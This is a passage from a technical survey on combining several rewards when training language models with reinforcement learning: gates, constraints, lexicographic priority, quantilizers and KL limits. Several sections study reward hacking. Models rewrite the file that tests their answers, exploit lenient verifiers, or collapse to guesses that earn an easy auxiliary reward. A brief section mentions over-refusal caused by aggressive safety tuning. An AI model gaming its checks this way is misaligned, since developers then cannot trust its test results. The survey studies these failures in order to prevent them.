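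*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the penalty on lost options usable for language model agents. It replaces the $Q$ values, which are hard to compute, with any scores that other models or rules can supply, and adjusts $\lambda$ automatically as the agent works.

Other researchers have looked for alternatives to optimising the average or the worst case over a range of rewards. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that contradictory rewards cancel when averaged, which can leave nothing to learn from. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that planning for the worst case can suppress useful improvements. It proposes minimising regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best possible result under each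 candidate reward. A candidate under which every answer scores badly then no longer dominates the decision.

A philosophical objection applies to all of these methods. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which reward function describes a person is different from being unsure whether any does. If there is no rate at which some of Alice's values can be traded off against each other, no reward in the range is the true one, and asking her more questions won't find one. The objection is weaker for choices between flights than for choices between, say, honesty and kindness. An assistant could still use the range to notice a conflict and leave the decision to her, but it couldn't assume that her answer revealed a rate of exchange she already had.

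## Letting one reward count only when the other is satisfied

Designers who know which reward matters more can use a *gate*, an aggregation rule that counts the other reward only when the more important one is satisfied. A gate might, for example, give credit for brevity only to correct answers. Gates take little compute, and in recent experiments they protected performance on the main task much better than sums did. However, they make the result depend heavily on the reward used as the condition.

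### Good on every count

An early version has no hard cut-off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked what reward to use if an answer should be good on several counts at once, such as helpful and harmless. Let $G$ be the event that people judge an answer good. They wanted the trained model to write each answer with a probability proportional to

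$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(G \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\gamma$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Under that penalty, the best policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{u/\gamma}$. The two expressions match if $u = \log P(G \mid x,y)$.

To get this probability from a reward model, they count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. With several rewards, the sum becomes

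$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so maximising $u$ maximises the chance that an answer is good on every count, provided the judgments are independent. Independence here means that, for a given prompt and answer, learning that people find the answer helpful doesn't change the chance that they find it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict across different answers. The assumption fails if both judgments depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose an answer about a medicine is both helpful and harmless if the dose it gives is right, and neither if the dose is wrong. If the dose has a 50% chance of being right, the answer has a 50% chance of being both helpful and harmless, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%.

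Wang and colleagues compare a balanced answer with a lopsided one. The table gives the chance that people prefer each to the reference answer.

| Answer | First property | Second property | Sum of raw scores | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total, so with $\gamma = 1$, training on the sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. Training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8. Each log-sigmoid term stays below zero no matter how high its score rises, so a high score can offset only a limited amount of the penalty from a low one.

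The reference answer also gives learned rewards a common zero point, which they otherwise lack, and the designer chooses references instead of weights. Training puts more emphasis on helpfulness when its reference is higher. Wang and colleagues set the reference at the median score of the starting model's answers or somewhat higher, depending on the experiment. Using the same fixed reference score for every prompt did worse than leaving the reward untransformed.

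They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same distance from the starting model, it produced more answers that improved on both than the best weighted sum they tried. The gap was widest when training had moved the model far. But the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

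With pass-or-fail rewards, the log-sigmoid sum gives no more protection than a plain sum. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a failed check scored −2.13 and a passed one −0.13, so each pass added two points, compared with one under a plain sum. GRPO removes this difference in scale, so each answer gets the same advantage under both rules. The models collapsed in the same way.

### A gate on the auxiliary reward

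Li and colleagues' own remedy was a hard gate. With a primary reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$f(R_P, R_A) = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for satisfying the auxiliary reward as well. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and $\lambda = 1$, there are four cases:

| Primary | Auxiliary | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
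| fails | fails | 0 |
| fails | passes | 0 |
| passes | fails | 0.5 |
| passes | passes | 1 |

Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers fixes the problem with small weights on hard prompts, where GRPO magnifies even a tiny bonus. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all earn 0, so the group has no effect on the policy.

Their second theorem uses the same choice between guessing and solving as their first. Under the gate, GRPO converges to solving from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, as long as solving sometimes succeeds ($\rho > 0$) and the rewards aren't perfectly compatible ($\eta < 1$). The average reward for solving exceeds that for guessing by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.405 when $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. Like the first theorem, this one ignores sampling noise and describes a limit that a real run may not reach. In one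 calculation, with $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, solving took 1.2 million updates to reach 99%.

The gate also worked well on real models. The table gives pass@4 with $\lambda = 1$.

| Model and auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Equal sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
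| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fast program | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B, fast program | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |

Gating the brevity reward made the larger model's answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did, at 175 tokens instead of 310. It also made 33.2% of them both correct and short, the highest share in these experiments. With the negative-answer reward, the gate had little to reward, and both models gave negative answers about as often as they did without it. When Li and colleagues trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the gated models kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy they had with correctness alone, while the models trained on the sum of the three rewards kept about 5%.

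Accuracy still fell by 3 to 5 points when the gate was used with the brevity reward, and the bonus itself may be the reason. The gate withholds the bonus from wrong answers, but a large bonus can still favour a less accurate method. The theorem assumes that guessing and solving satisfy both rewards equally often. Suppose instead that a model can choose between a short method that is right 50% of the time and a long one that is right 90% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the short method earns 0.50 on average and the long one 0.45, so training favours the short one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the long method earns 0.82, well above the short one.

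### Choosing which reward is in charge

A developer usually knows that correctness matters more than brevity. When the order of priority is less clear, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measuring how much each copy has changed, and giving priority to the reward that changed the model least.

The test is based on the idea that exploiting a flawed or easy reward often requires behaviour the original model almost never shows, such as answering every problem with the same negative number. It samples text from the trained copy and measures how much more likely the copy is to write that text than the original model was. The auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as correctness did on mathematics, and between 12 and 21 times as far on programming, so the test picked correctness every time. Measuring the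 divergence on the original model's text would have picked brevity for Qwen3-4B, because that text contains almost none of the new behaviour.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward isn't necessarily important just because training on it moves the policy only a little. In their simplified model, the distance the policy moves when fully trained on one reward is minus the logarithm of how often it already used the strategy that reward favours. If a model already writes briefly 95% of the time and solves problems 30% of the time, the distances are 0.05 for brevity and 1.20 for correctness. Because brevity has the smaller distance, correctness would count only when the answer is brief, and a long correct answer would earn nothing.

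### Gates on graded scores

The guarantee for any $\lambda$ also needs pass-or-fail scores. In the three-outcome example, put source 1 in charge. B scores 0, and the other two outcomes score

$$f(A) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad f(C) = \frac{0.6\,(1 + 0.6\lambda)}{1+\lambda}$$

A wins only while $1 > 0.6 + 0.36\lambda$, or $\lambda$ is below about 1.11. Above that, C wins, even though neither source ranks it first. With a graded score, the gate can be partly open, and $\lambda$ becomes another weight to tune.

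A developer could turn source 1 into a pass-or-fail reward by setting a pass mark. If the mark is above 0.6, C fails and A wins at every positive $\lambda$. If it is 0.6 or lower, both pass, and C wins at every positive $\lambda$ because it also earns some of the bonus. The outcome now depends on the pass mark, and a learned reward has no natural pass mark.

When the gating reward is negative, the gate penalises answers for satisfying the auxiliary reward. For example, if the gating reward is −1 and $\lambda = 1$, the combined reward is −0.5 for an answer that fails the auxiliary reward and −1 for one that satisfies it. Like the minimum, a gate needs a meaningful zero, which a unit test has and a preference score doesn't.

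### Learned scores in bands set by a verifier

Tao and colleagues designed their method, HERO, to combine a verifier with a learned reward that has no fixed scale. It first splits a prompt's sampled answers into those that passed the verifier and those that failed. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores to run from 0 to 1:

$$m = \frac{r - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

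Here $r$ is the answer's learned score, $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest learned scores in its set, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each answer's reward, before any weighting of prompts, is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if it failed} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta m & \text{if it passed} \end{cases}$$

For problems that are easy to check, Tao and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, so failed answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose two answers passed, with learned scores of 2 and 6, and three failed, with learned scores of 1, 3 and 9. A plain sum of the two rewards would rank the failed answer with the 9 first. HERO gives that answer 0.05 and the two passed answers 0.95 and 1.05. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, no learned score can rank a failed answer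 above a passed one.

When trained on easy-to-verify problems, HERO scored 66.3 on hard-to-verify tests, about nine points above the verifier alone. On easy-to-verify tests, it scored 62.0, compared with 58.3 for the verifier alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. When the training problems were hard to verify, HERO's lead over the verifier on hard-to-verify tests shrank to about two points, 56.5 against 54.2.

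HERO also gives more weight to some prompts than to others, but most of its gain remains without this weighting. On one hard-to-verify test set, the verifier alone scored 61.0, and plain weighted sums of the two rewards scored 60.2 to 61.4. HERO scored 69.4 without the prompt weights and 73.2 with them. So combining the rewards hardly helped until the verifier limited what the learned score could change. Using a reward model about ten times as large made little difference.

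### Learned scores only when every answer fails

Li and colleagues' gate ignores the auxiliary reward when an answer fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does nearly the reverse with a *process reward model*, a learned reward that scores each step of a solution. If at least one sampled answer to a prompt passes the verifier, training uses the verifier alone. VeriGate uses the step scores only when all the answers fail, which is when GRPO would normally learn nothing from the prompt.

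Prompts on which every answer fails are common. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, they made up 45.6% of the MATH dataset and 82.9% of the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the data, they still made up 39.9% and 78.2%.

VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same answer:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in answer $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore get 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The first step looks good on its own but gets less credit than a first step followed by strong ones. VeriGate then standardises these values across all the steps in the group, so raising every one of them by the same amount has no effect. But a sum of positive scores also favours answers with more steps. Ten mediocre steps worth 0.5 each give the first step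 5 points, while four perfect ones worth 1 each give it only 4.

The results for the smaller model show how much the gate matters. The table averages accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per answer | 10.0% |
| The same, used only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7% |
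| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of VeriGate's improvement over the verifier came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. There is therefore stronger evidence that the gate prevents harm than that the step scores help much.

### Correct answers that resemble demonstrations

A gate can also bring in a reward learned from demonstrations. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own outputs. The reward is

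$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the verifier}] \cdot D(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, so a habit that becomes much more common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations starts to lower the reward.

In their bug-fixing test, the demonstrations were people's repairs to faulty programs. Training on unit tests alone improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite an instruction not to. The gated reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as the tests alone did, and kept edits close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator alone gave small edits but didn't improve accuracy.

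The method also worked on short stories, where a language model judge replaced the verifier. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A model trained on the judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human ones.

Li and colleagues' gate approaches this product as $\lambda$ grows without limit. An answer that scores 0 on either reward then scores 0 overall. In the three-outcome example, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.36, so the product doesn't prevent that new optimum. But requiring both rewards helps when the verifier is flawed. Damani and colleagues tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which the model could rewrite the file that tested its answer. When trained on the test result alone, the model learned to do so, and it cheated in over 96% of its answers at every KL penalty strength they tried.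 With the gated reward, it cheated in about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations showed cheating.

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards. On bug fixing this worked about as well as multiplying them, but on the puzzles a cheating answer still earned a full point for passing the test. When the rewards were multiplied, it earned almost nothing once the discriminator recognised it. GRPO's rescaling limits this protection too. If a cheating answer earns 0.09 and the other seven in its group earn 0, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had earned a full point. The discriminator can steer the policy away from cheating only if some honest answers in the group also pass the test.

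The discriminator needs suitable demonstrations and can rely on superficial differences. When it read whole stories, it relied mainly on length, and the policy's story length rose and fell repeatedly during training. Damani and colleagues made training more stable by giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone, but they didn't eliminate the instability of training two models against each other.

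### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

With a gate, one reward alone determines whether the other counts, so its errors matter more than they would in a sum. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. A small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. At the start of reinforcement learning, about 30% of the model's answers were correct and another 30% were wrong but accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

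Training doesn't always go this way. In a simpler setting, correctness improved throughout when errors initially made up 10% of the accepted answers. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Moya and colleagues show that part of the push towards accepted errors is proportional to their current share, so an increase in these errors can lead to further increases.

They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the verifier's marks alone. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier and the same marks, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The training updates and records are then the same too, so an alarm that uses only those records must go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers in one of the possible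 worlds.

Some outside information about correctness is therefore necessary. Moya and colleagues used audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction pushes the policy away from the errors the audits find, but removes any part of that push that would change how often the verifier accepts answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The method assumes the audits are right. The errors in this task were also all similar, so a sample of them was informative about the rest.

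An auxiliary reward behind such a gate can help or hurt. With a brevity bonus and $\lambda = 1$, a short wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns 1, while a long correct one earns 0.5. The discriminator in the arithmetic puzzles helped because it added information about cheating that the verifier lacked. A learned reward in HERO could do the same by scoring correct answers above wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but if it scores the wrong answers higher, it will make them more common.

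### Verifiers that reject right answers

Strict checkers make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. On the 750 hard-to-check answers that Tao and colleagues examined, one widely used rule accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones. Its acceptances are reliable, but under Li and colleagues' gate the roughly nine in ten correct answers it rejects would earn nothing, however good they are on other counts. Under HERO, with the wider bands that Tao and colleagues set for hard-to-verify problems ($\alpha = \beta = 0.1$), each would score at most 0.1, below any answer that passed.

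This can stop training from improving accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems where a verifier had rejected the model's answers, using the verifier alone left average accuracy on easy-to-verify tests at 47.4%, slightly below the 48.2% before reinforcement learning. Using the reward model alone raised it to 55.1%, and HERO raised it to 56.8%. HERO avoided the decline because it can still learn from a group in which every answer fails.

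### Ranking answers when none is right

That escape relies entirely on the learned score. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO rescales HERO's narrow band to full size, as it does a term with a small weight in a sum. The choice of $\alpha$ then makes almost no difference, and the learned reward alone determines which answers training reinforces. If all the answers are wrong, the learned reward may favour one that is nearly correct or one that is merely persuasive.

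Tao and colleagues measured how well their reward model ranked answers in groups that contained both passing and failing answers. In the median group, it ranked a passing answer above a failing one 92% of the time, but in about 14% of groups it did little better than chance. These figures don't show how well it ranks answers when all of them are wrong.

VeriGate uses its step scores only on such prompts, where the scores are also least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. In a comparison where fewer than 2% of answers were correct, a second process reward model gave VeriGate's solutions a score of 0.14, against 0.03 for those of a model trained on the combined step scores, but VeriGate's solutions were not correct more often. VeriGate's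 steps may have been better, or the two process reward models may have shared some biases.

When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. HERO didn't collapse like this in their reported results, but its bands offer less protection the more prompts there are on which every answer fails. A developer can avoid the risk by using Li and colleagues' gate, under which the model learns nothing from those prompts. On DAPO-MATH, that would have meant giving up about four prompts in five at the start of training.

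## Constraints, strict priorities and limits on optimisation

A gate determines whether a reward counts for each individual answer. A developer can instead require one reward to reach a chosen average level and maximise the other subject to that constraint. Levels, such as 95% or 99% of answers passing a safety check, are easier to think about than weights.

### A floor under one reward

With two sources, the constrained problem is

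$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_2(\pi) \ge \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the floor. The usual way to solve it is with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, a weight that can't go below zero:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; J_1(\pi) + \mu\,\big(J_2(\pi) - \theta\big)$$

At any given moment, the policy trains on the ordinary weighted sum $R_1 + \mu R_2$. But the training program also updates the weight after each batch, with step size $\eta$:

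$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\theta - J_2(\pi))\big)$$

Source 2's weight rises while source 2 is below its floor and falls while source 2 is above it. If the process settles, either source 2 is exactly at the floor or its weight is zero.

In the three-outcome example, suppose source 2 must average at least 0.5. The best policy then gives C five times in six and A once in six, averaging 0.5 from source 2 and 0.67 from source 1. The constraint's multiplier is 2/3, and at that weight A and C tie with a total of 1. This is the same weighting as $b = 0.6$, where the best outcome under the plain sum switches from C to A. If C omits the warning about a drug interaction, five answers in six lack it.

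Because A and C tie, a slightly lower weight makes A the best answer every time, and a slightly higher one makes C the best. Training can therefore swing between the two, even if the average policy over time is right. A KL penalty helps. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that with the penalty there is only one best policy, and that the multiplier method has the same solution as the constrained problem if some policy exceeds the floor by a margin. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average.

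A floor on the average still lets one answer in six score zero on source 2. That may be acceptable if source 2 measures brevity, but not if it measures safety. A floor of 0.5 on every answer would rule out A and leave C. A floor on every answer can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. If C scored only 0.45 from each source, a floor of 0.4 on every answer would select it, while the same floor on the average would give a mixture of A and B.

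*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly argues that blocking an action can work better than giving it a large negative reward, since a larger reward later can outweigh the penalty. But blocking requires people to know which actions lead to unacceptable outcomes.

### Capping rewards where they stop being useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from optimising a reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward came from METEOR, a formula that scores how much the model's line overlaps in words and synonyms with the line a person wrote. The other came from a learned classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question.

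The stand-in for the true reward was the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. These were chosen because pushing either source too far would eventually lower them, and were not an attempt to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for over-optimisation but provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

They first trained on each source alone, without a KL penalty, and each time the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the source's value at the peak its *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both sources together, and its peak was not at the two separate proxy points. They attribute the shift to correlation between the sources, since training on one also changes the other. A cap that is right for a reward on its own can therefore be wrong when rewards are combined. No single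 run had reached the predicted peak, but using it as the target later worked better than using the separate proxy points.

The best version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding METEOR at 0.23 and the intent score at 0.48. Its multipliers could become negative, so a source above its target lowered the total. A version with floors but no caps did almost as well, although the intent score drifted past its target. Both beat ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and the first also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long. A third version maximised the weighted sum with a cap on each source, but it did worse, probably because its multipliers swung widely.

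The targets had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With targets 10% too high, training pushed the sources past the point where they were useful. A cap can limit the damage from an inherited flaw, which reweighting alone may not do, but the developer has to measure true quality to know where to set it. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets during a single run. This saved computation, though they caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

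### Safety as the constraint

Safe RLHF (2023) applied constrained optimisation to chatbots by treating helpfulness as a reward to maximise and harm as a cost to limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for safety constraints that hold with high confidence. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses constraints to balance helpfulness and safety, and notes that aggressive safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests. A minimum safety requirement reduces the pressure to refuse, because the model gets no extra reward for exceeding it.

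Developers now use the same form for other goals. *HIPO* (2026) maximises usefulness to the user while keeping compliance with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above a threshold. Once compliance is high enough, its multiplier falls to zero and training focuses on usefulness to the user. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the length of answers with a multiplier that adjusts during training.

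A floor applies only to the measured score. If a learned safety model misses some kinds of harm, a policy can meet the floor with answers that cause those harms, and the multiplier will fall just as it would if the answers were safe.

### Why a constraint on brevity collapsed

Li and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, in their mathematics experiments. With the brevity reward, training maximised correctness under the constraint that at least half of the answers be short. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.222, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum.

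The table shows the results for single answers.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | Qwen3-1.7B, short | Qwen3-4B, correct | Qwen3-4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.0% | 11.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| At least half short | 12.7% | 100% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Gate | 28.2% | 55.0% | 43.8% | 70.5% |

The gated models also met the constraint and were more than twice as accurate. So the constraint allowed a better policy than the nine-token guesses, but training had failed to find one.

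The multiplier started at 0.5. Once most answers were short, it fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the models then trained on correctness alone. They never recovered, presumably because they had almost stopped writing worked solutions by then, which left the correctness reward with only guesses to reinforce. Both Llama models, which could already solve about half of their problems, kept their accuracy above 60% under the same method.

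GRPO probably contributed to the collapse of Li and colleagues' runs. When no answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier, as it would any other weight, so the push toward brevity stays at full strength until the multiplier reaches exactly zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that changing one multiplier under this division also changes how much the reward and all the other constraints count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) omits the division from its Lagrangian method because dividing changes the gradient. Omitting it might not have prevented the collapse in Li and colleagues' runs, since their equal sum also collapsed without it.

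With the reward for negative answers, the constraint itself caused the failure. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a model that gives negative answers half the time must get at least 45% of the problems wrong. Pass@4 was 0.035 and 0.040 for the two Qwen models.

These runs show that a moving weight is no safer than a fixed one if the model collapses before the weight can adjust. They don't test a floor on correctness, a more natural choice for a developer worried about losing accuracy. Such a floor would have to be attainable, and it wouldn't fix GRPO's problem with hard prompts.

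### Strict priority

A developer who doesn't know what level is attainable can rank the rewards instead. In a *lexicographic* order, the second reward matters only between policies that tie on the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define this as narrowing the set of policies one reward at a time. With two sources, the first step keeps the policies whose average reward under source 1 is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and the second chooses the one among them that does best under source 2.

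With $\epsilon = 0$, giving source 1 priority selects A, and giving source 2 priority selects B. An exact priority can't create a new optimum, because whatever it selects is best under the source given priority. But A earns nothing from source 2, so if both sources were meant to count, selecting A is a takeover by source 1.

A tolerance restores the second source's influence. If the policy may lose up to 0.1 on source 1, the best policy chooses A three times in four and C once in four. At a tolerance of 0.4, it always chooses C. The tolerance therefore acts like a weight, and the developer again has to choose its value.

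The influence of a lower-priority reward depends on the reward above it. A pass-or-fail verifier produces many ties, so a preference model placed below it can still rank the correct answers. But if the preference model comes first and small differences in its score don't count as ties, a lead of a thousandth of a point outweighs any gain in a lower-priority reward for brevity.

Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies under certain conditions, though the agents may act unsafely while learning. They then tested the algorithms in a grid world with unsafe squares, ranking safety above performance. One of their agents was the safest but earned no reward. Two others earned more reward than any other method that took safety into account, and were about as safe as two of the three rival methods.

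In a simulated road junction, no method had noticeably fewer collisions than a car acting at random, but the cars still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It also means that a car can learn to pursue the lower priority when the higher one is too hard to learn, and designers might prefer that a car stop driving if it can't avoid collisions.

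Earlier methods had worse problems. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes them as heuristics without guarantees, some of which could fail to reach the goal.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, apply a softer priority to the advantages. Their method, PAPO, standardises each reward separately within the group. If the primary and auxiliary advantages have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the auxiliary one. If they conflict, it uses

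$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor in brackets is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage but not reverse it.

In the earlier group of six correct long answers, one short wrong answer and one long wrong answer, MO-GRPO gives the short wrong answer 0.91 and each correct answer 0.20. With $\alpha = 1$, PAPO gives them −0.16 and 0.25 respectively, before a final rescaling that keeps their order. PAPO had the best results on the primary objective in the experiments across several domains and models.

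The guarantee doesn't cover groups in which every answer fails. All the primary advantages in such a group are zero, so only the auxiliary term is left, and the final rescaling cancels $\alpha$. Like a weighted sum, and unlike a gate, PAPO therefore trains on the auxiliary reward at full strength on the hardest prompts.

### Limits on how far the policy can move

Aggregation rules change which policy is best. Whichever rule is used, a developer can also limit how far training moves the model towards that policy. The protection then comes from staying close to the starting model, whose behaviour the developer has already observed.

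The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes this exact. It ranks the starting model's possible answers by reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of them. No answer can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[c]$$

If the starting model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000, even if the reward favours dangerous answers. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

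Suppose the starting model almost always gives A or B, and gives C, which omits the drug warning, 1% of the time. Maximising the sum would raise C's share to 100%, while the quantilizer raises it to 10%. With a KL penalty, the increase depends on the size of the error. C leads by 0.2 points, so its share rises to about 7% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, and to more than 99% with a coefficient of 0.02.

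The same bound limits improvement. Before training, 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were both correct and short. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could raise that to at most 3%, whereas the gate reached 33.2%. If the starting model already behaves badly one time in ten, the bound at this $q$ allows the quantilizer to behave badly every time.

Li and colleagues cite work by Kwa and others showing that KL penalties alone can also fail when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. If the model overrates one kind of answer by 10,000 points, raising that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. The training score then rises sharply while nearly all the answers stay the same.

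Developers often strengthen the penalty when the divergence exceeds a target and weaken it otherwise. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this makes the penalty's strength a Lagrange multiplier, with the target as its constraint.

For agents that take many steps, a penalty on actions can miss large changes in where those actions lead. One unusual turn can take a car onto a road that the starting policy never used. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and let $\Delta$ be each reward's average gain in standard deviations. Then

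$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the frequencies have moved. It is the average, under the starting policy, of the squared relative change in each frequency. The bound holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can add at most the square-root term.

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 at $\chi^2 = 1$ guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 1.5 at $\chi^2 = 9$ does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is about −0.38. The proxy can be any combination of rewards, but the developer has to estimate $r$, and in some environments the bound is never above zero.

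### Steering towards places where the reward is accurate

Keeping a policy close to its starting model is a rough way to keep it where a learned reward is accurate. Dai and colleagues argue that KL penalties and Moskovitz and colleagues' caps both keep the policy near the starting model even where the reward model has plenty of data. Their own method learns which next tokens are plausible in the reward model's training answers, gives every other token the lowest possible value, and leaves the values of plausible tokens unpenalised. In their tests, this prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives. But it can't correct a reward model that misjudges text similar to its training data, and it discourages good answers unlike any in that data.

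Ackermann and colleagues don't tie the policy to earlier text at all. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

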